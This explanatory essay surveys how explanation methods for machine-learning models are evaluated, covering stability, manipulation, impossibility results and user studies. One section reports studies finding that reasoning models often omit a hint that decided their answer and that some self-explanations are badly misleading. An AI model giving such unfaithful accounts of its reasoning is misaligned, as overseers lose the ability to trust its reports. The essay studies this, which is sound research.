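A gradient is faithful only in the narrow sense that it correctly gives the model's response to a tiny change. When a score is saturated, a word's gradient can be zero even though the word mattered. Wagner writes in notes on the tutorial that plain gradient maps do not work well in practice. Most of the randomization evidence comes from images. Binder and colleagues report that, in one study that included text, the same method could perform very differently depending on the model and task. A good result on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on film reviews.

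### Stability

Lakkaraju and colleagues also want explanations to be stable, so that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. They measure this with a local Lipschitz estimate. If E(x) is the explanation of input x, the estimate is the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over the inputs x′ close to x, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A large value means that a small step in the input can cause a large jump in the explanation.

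Suppose a diagnostic model's score is the larger of two test results, max(x₁, x₂). Anna's results are (0.51, 0.50) and Ben's are (0.50, 0.51), so both score 0.51. The gradient explanation is (1, 0) for Anna and (0, 1) for Ben. The distance between the explanations is 1.414, which is 100 times the distance between the inputs, 0.01414.

Both explanations are still correct, since a tiny rise in Anna's second result would not change the score. An unstable explanation can be faithful, because the instability may come from the model. SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, gives Anna about (0.53, 0.47) and Ben about (0.47, 0.53), and the ratio falls to about 6. These explanations are steadier and perhaps more useful to a doctor, but they describe the model's average behaviour around each patient.

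Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compared LIME and SHAP on a linear model and a small neural network. Both methods gave stable explanations of the linear model, but their explanations of the network varied a lot between neighbouring points. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved that smoother models guarantee more stable explanations for several methods, including SHAP. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME are stable, though less so when the noise is small or the model's gradients are large.

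Stability can also conflict with accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) addresses the lack of ground truth by explaining models simple enough that the correct explanation is known. Of the three methods compared, LIME was the least stable and the most accurate. A bank that chose its explanation method for stability alone could end up with a less accurate one.

LIME can also give the same applicant two different explanations from the same model, because it draws new random variants each time it runs, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that Lee and colleagues saw LIME colour the same parts of an image differently on repeated runs. The NeurIPS slides cite similar findings by Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen on the random seed, the number of variants and the size of the image patches. Using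 more variants reduces the differences caused by random sampling, but halving their spread generally takes four times as many runs of the model.

### Manipulation and proposed remedies

Someone can also alter a model or an input to make the explanation misleading. A reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence when outsiders can't inspect the model and its vendor has something to hide. The slides mention defences by Anders and colleagues, but most of the listed remedies address unintentional errors.

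Slack, Hilgard, Singh and Lakkaraju developed Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP, which attach a range to each score. A user can ask for enough variants to put the true importance within 0.5 of the estimate with 95% confidence. This handles variation from the random seed well, because a user who sees a wide range knows that another run might give a different answer.

The "true importance" here, though, is the score the method would reach with unlimited variants. In the "not bad" example there are only four possible texts, so LIME can try them all and there is no sampling error. The best equally weighted linear fit still misses each probability by 0.225, because it cannot express how the two words combine. The Bayesian version can report such a poor fit but cannot remove it.

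Lakkaraju and other co-authors proposed training explanations to be robust to shifts in the data. Their method looks for the explanation with the smallest worst-case disagreement with the black box across a range of shifts. A hospital whose patients change over time might prefer this. The method protects only against the shifts that its designers allowed for, and preparing for the worst case can reduce accuracy somewhat on ordinary patients.

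Garreau and von Luxburg analysed LIME theoretically on tabular data, for the case where the black box is linear. On average, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, so they point in the right direction. But even in this easy case, the local error stays above zero with high probability. LIME sorts each column into bins before fitting, and a model fitted to bins cannot reproduce a straight line exactly.

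In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim studied methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from a baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). They proved that, for model classes as flexible as most neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output.

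For a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). If that difference is 0.3, the score may still be rising at 1, or it may have peaked earlier and be falling. A loan applicant who sees that income contributed +0.3 therefore cannot infer that more income would raise the score.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and which answer this question by definition. It also does not rule out finding the answer. Bilodeau and co-authors recommend choosing a concrete question and then querying the model directly. For the applicant, that means entering a higher income and seeing how the prediction changes.

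### Explanations that a model writes itself

The EMNLP presenters warned that a model's written explanation may not explain its prediction. This warning has become much more important since 2020, because language models can now explain their answers in fluent prose and many write out their reasoning before answering.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' step-by-step reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and looked at cases where adding the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer. In those cases the researchers knew that the hint had influenced the model, which gave them some of the ground truth that is usually missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek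 R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse. The results show that step-by-step reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues reached a more favourable result with a different test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They had other language models predict how a model would answer altered versions of a question, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' unaided accuracy and a perfect score. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

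These results are compatible because a model can truthfully write that it gives most weight to a patient's symptoms, which helps someone predict its next answer, and still leave out the hint that changed its current one. The NeurIPS tutorial defined an explanation as a description of behaviour, and by that standard improved prediction counts as evidence of faithfulness. But it gives much less assurance to an auditor who needs to know whether a particular factor, such as an applicant's race, affected a particular decision.

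## Testing whether an explanation helps people

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person reading it. Lakkaraju and colleagues advise deciding what an explanation is for, then choosing a test that fits that purpose. They distinguish three purposes.

| Purpose | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the model's behaviour | Remove or add the parts that the explanation ranks highest | How fast the model's confidence changes |
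| Understand the model's behaviour | People predict the model's output on new inputs | How often they are right |
| Debug the model | People look for a planted fault, or pick the better of two models | Whether they find it |
| Make decisions | People do a task with the model's help | How accurate the team is |

The first test, called a deletion test, doesn't involve people. Software removes pixels or words from the input, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's confidence as it falls. A steep early fall suggests that the ranking is right. An insertion test starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so a steep early rise suggests the same.

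In the "not bad" example, the probability falls further when "not" is deleted first, so a ranking with "not" on top scores better on the test. But the method that scores words by deleting them one at a time always does best on this first step, because it computes the same quantity that the test measures. A good score may therefore reflect the method's similarity to the test more than whether people would learn anything from the explanation.

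For tests with people, the EMNLP presenters recommended comparing explanations with simply showing the model's confidence, which, according to Wagner, they called a strong baseline. Confidence is a single number that most models already produce, and it may be enough to warn someone to be careful. If researchers compare explanations with nothing, they could credit the explanations with a benefit that this number would have provided.

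### Predicting what a model will do

Simulatability is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's output on new inputs. It is easy to measure badly. For example, a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of an input already knows the model's output for it.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid such problems. They tested people on inputs other than the ones they had explained, and measured how well people did before seeing any explanations. The model was wrong on half the inputs they chose, so people couldn't succeed just by giving the correct label. In a second, "counterfactual" test, people saw an input and its explanation, then predicted what the model would do with an edited version of the input.

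The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course, gave 2,166 responses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. On the census records, LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points from an average of 71%, with a margin of error of 9 points. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point, with a margin of error of 10.

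The only other clear success was a "prototype" method, which raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. This method is a separate neural network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples. It does not explain an existing black box, so only one post hoc method clearly succeeded. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and one in 20 would pass the usual threshold for significance by chance. Because the margins of error are wide, some of the other methods may also help, but too little for this study to detect. The NeurIPS slides list the two successes as evidence that explanations help people simulate a model, and leave out the failures.

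Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. Asking users whether they like an explanation may therefore reveal little about whether it helps them.

*ALMANACS* (2023) turns simulatability into an automated benchmark for language models. A second language model stands in for the person and predicts the first model's answers to yes/no questions. The new questions differ systematically from the explained ones, so the predictor cannot succeed just by filling in gaps between examples it has seen. Averaged over all topics, none of the explanation methods in the benchmark improved the predictions compared with giving no explanation.

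### Finding faults

The best-known success in debugging is the husky study in the LIME paper. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

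These changes are large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. It also had no good classifier for the students to accept, so the result would have looked the same if the explanations had made them suspicious of every model.

The LIME paper's other debugging test avoids part of this problem because it measures accuracy instead of trust. LIME highlighted the words used by a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones, and crowd workers with no training in machine learning struck out those that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in all, the classifier was much more accurate on web pages from another source.

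In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) included a sound model as well as faulty ones. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each tester saw pictures, the model's predicted labels and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

The testers rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Saliency maps matter more when a model relies on the background, since such a model can still give the right label. Most testers noticed that the maps for this model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. With maps from integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the sound model and the one that relied on the background.

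In a separate test with birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues found that the attribution methods did highlight a misleading background. The maps gave the testers the information they needed, but the testers did not reliably act on it.

They also had an advantage that real users often lack, because a bamboo forest is easy to recognise in a map. Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim followed this up in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), where the user does not know in advance which misleading signal to look for. The methods did badly, especially for signals such as a slight blur, which has no location to highlight. Some attributions also made a model appear to rely on a misleading signal when it did not.

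### Seeing the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can read the model itself. Their paper, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some saw these numbers and others saw only the prediction. One version of the model used two features and another used eight, but their predictions for the test apartments were almost always the same.

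People who could see the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, even on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate.

The more surprising result came from an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see this number corrected the estimate less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note saying the apartment was unusual, the difference nearly disappeared.

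Lakkaraju and colleagues cite this as evidence that explanations are hard to use for debugging. But the participants saw the actual model, and it was very simple, so the result is also a warning for anyone who follows the tutorial's first piece of advice and builds an interpretable model. The people who were best at predicting the model were not the best at catching its mistakes, so an explanation that serves one purpose in the table may not serve another. The participants were members of the public doing a short paid task, and someone with relevant expertise, such as an estate agent, might still have noticed the bathrooms.

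Experts can have the opposite problem of trusting a tool they do not understand. The slides cite Kaur and colleagues, who watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools and surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, partly because the charts looked good and the tools were publicly available.

### Making decisions with a model's help

Many studies had reported that explanations help people make better decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the model was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the model 75%, and the model alone 87%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such a model will make them more accurate, but the model would be more accurate still on its own.

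Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school admission test, and ended up with about 100 people in each condition. They paid workers a bonus for beating the model, to discourage them from copying its answers.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Accuracy was 88% when a LIME explanation was added, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, and explanations written by a human expert did no better.

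The average combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it either way. A highlighted phrase such as "great taste" is a reason to call a review positive, and it is just as persuasive when the rest of the review is negative. The book reviews were an exception, because most people could see the model's mistakes there for themselves.

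People also valued help that did not improve their work. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert explanations rated the model's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

Later evidence is consistent with this. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so few involved systems that can discuss an answer at length.

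### An accurate explanation that misleads

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) looked at what happens when someone tries to deceive the participants, which nobody was doing in the studies above.

An explanation's fidelity is how often it gives the same answers as the model. An explanation can have perfect fidelity without naming the feature the model uses, if it uses a correlated feature instead. Suppose that in some town everyone north of the river belongs to one race and everyone south of it to another, and a model refuses bail based on race alone. The explanation "refuse bail to people who live south of the river" matches the model's decision in every case, so its fidelity is 100%, but it never mentions race.

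To test whether this fools people, Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts a bail model should and should not use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither fact the students most wanted, along with three explanations of it. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

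| What students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The students had read a warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes. It did not protect them.

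According to both the NeurIPS slides and the paper, students trusted the model 9.8 times more when they saw the misleading explanation, but the percentages in the paper give 9.7. The gap is probably due to rounding, since eight students out of nine and one out of 11 would give 9.8. The exact figure means little with groups this small, because the ratio would have been about half as large if one more student had trusted the model after seeing it directly. The finding that leaving out race and gender changed most students' minds is much more reliable.

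A regulator could guard against this by changing a defendant's race in the input, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the decision changes. Demanding higher fidelity would not work. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a related remedy on six more students, who could ask for separate explanations for defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model.

### Why the results conflict

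Lakkaraju and colleagues say the evidence on whether explanations are useful is mixed. Benchmarks and tests with simulated users tend to favour explanations, while recent studies with real users show limited benefits. The common evaluation flaws they list account for some of this difference.

Planted faults are often too obvious. Snow behind every wolf is easy to name once a picture highlights it, but a fault such as blur is harder to name. The test inputs can also be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal's software edited one film review to read "vibrant with devoid events", and it is unclear how a good explanation should lead people to expect a model to respond to that phrase. Deletion tests have a similar problem, because a photograph with holes in it may confuse a model whichever pixels are missing.

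Some researchers score an explanation by how closely it matches the reasons a person would give. This penalises an accurate explanation of a model that reasons badly. Others use automated metrics, which a method's designers can optimise for directly.

The results of user studies depend on the interface, the wording, the participants and their incentives, and machine learning researchers are seldom trained to run such studies. Even a small change to the procedure can affect the results. In the third apartment experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who could read the model then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

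These flaws do not all favour explanations, so correcting them would not necessarily make the results more negative. Some of the results also only seem to conflict. LIME can help a student notice that a model relies on snow without helping a crowd worker judge a beer review, because the student is looking for a fault in the model and the worker for the right answer.

### Letting people ask questions

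Both tutorials called for more work with the people who use explanations. According to Wagner, the EMNLP presenters' suggestions for new research included building interfaces for end users, and Singh worked on this with Lakkaraju and others. For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), they interviewed doctors, other healthcare workers and policymakers about what they wanted from explanations. The interviewees strongly preferred explanations they could question in ordinary language to a single fixed chart.

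Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction, which practitioners can't see from a single chart. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such disagreements. The researchers confirmed that popular methods often disagree about which features matter most, their order, and the direction of their effects. Data scientists commonly settled these conflicts in ad hoc ways, such as choosing a favourite method.

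Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as in the "not bad" example. But a lender with several explanations available can pick the most flattering one.

Slack, Krishna, Lakkaraju and Singh built TalkToModel (2023) partly in response to these problems. A user types a question, such as what would happen if a patient's glucose were lower. A language model translates the question into a structured query. The software runs that query on the model being explained and puts the result into a sentence, so the answer is calculated rather than guessed by the language model. When a question calls for feature attributions, the software compares several methods and uses the one that best matches the model's behaviour.

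The developers compared TalkToModel with a point-and-click dashboard on a model that predicts diabetes. 73% of 45 healthcare workers agreed that they would rather use TalkToModel, and 85% of 13 machine learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use. These figures show that people like asking questions, but not that they make better decisions about patients as a result, and Hase and Bansal's ratings are a reason not to assume that they do. A conversation also helps only those who think to ask the right question. The law students who were suspicious about race could have exposed the bail model with one query, but a user without that suspicion might never try it.

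### Five demands on a new method

Lakkaraju and colleagues ended the NeurIPS tutorial with five things they expect from anyone who introduces a new explanation method:

- Identify the people it should help.
- State clearly what it will let them do or understand.
- Analyse its limitations and weaknesses carefully, and report them.
- Run rigorous user studies, preferably with the people it is meant for, to find out whether it has the intended effect.
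- Support claims about explainability with measurements, not anecdotes.
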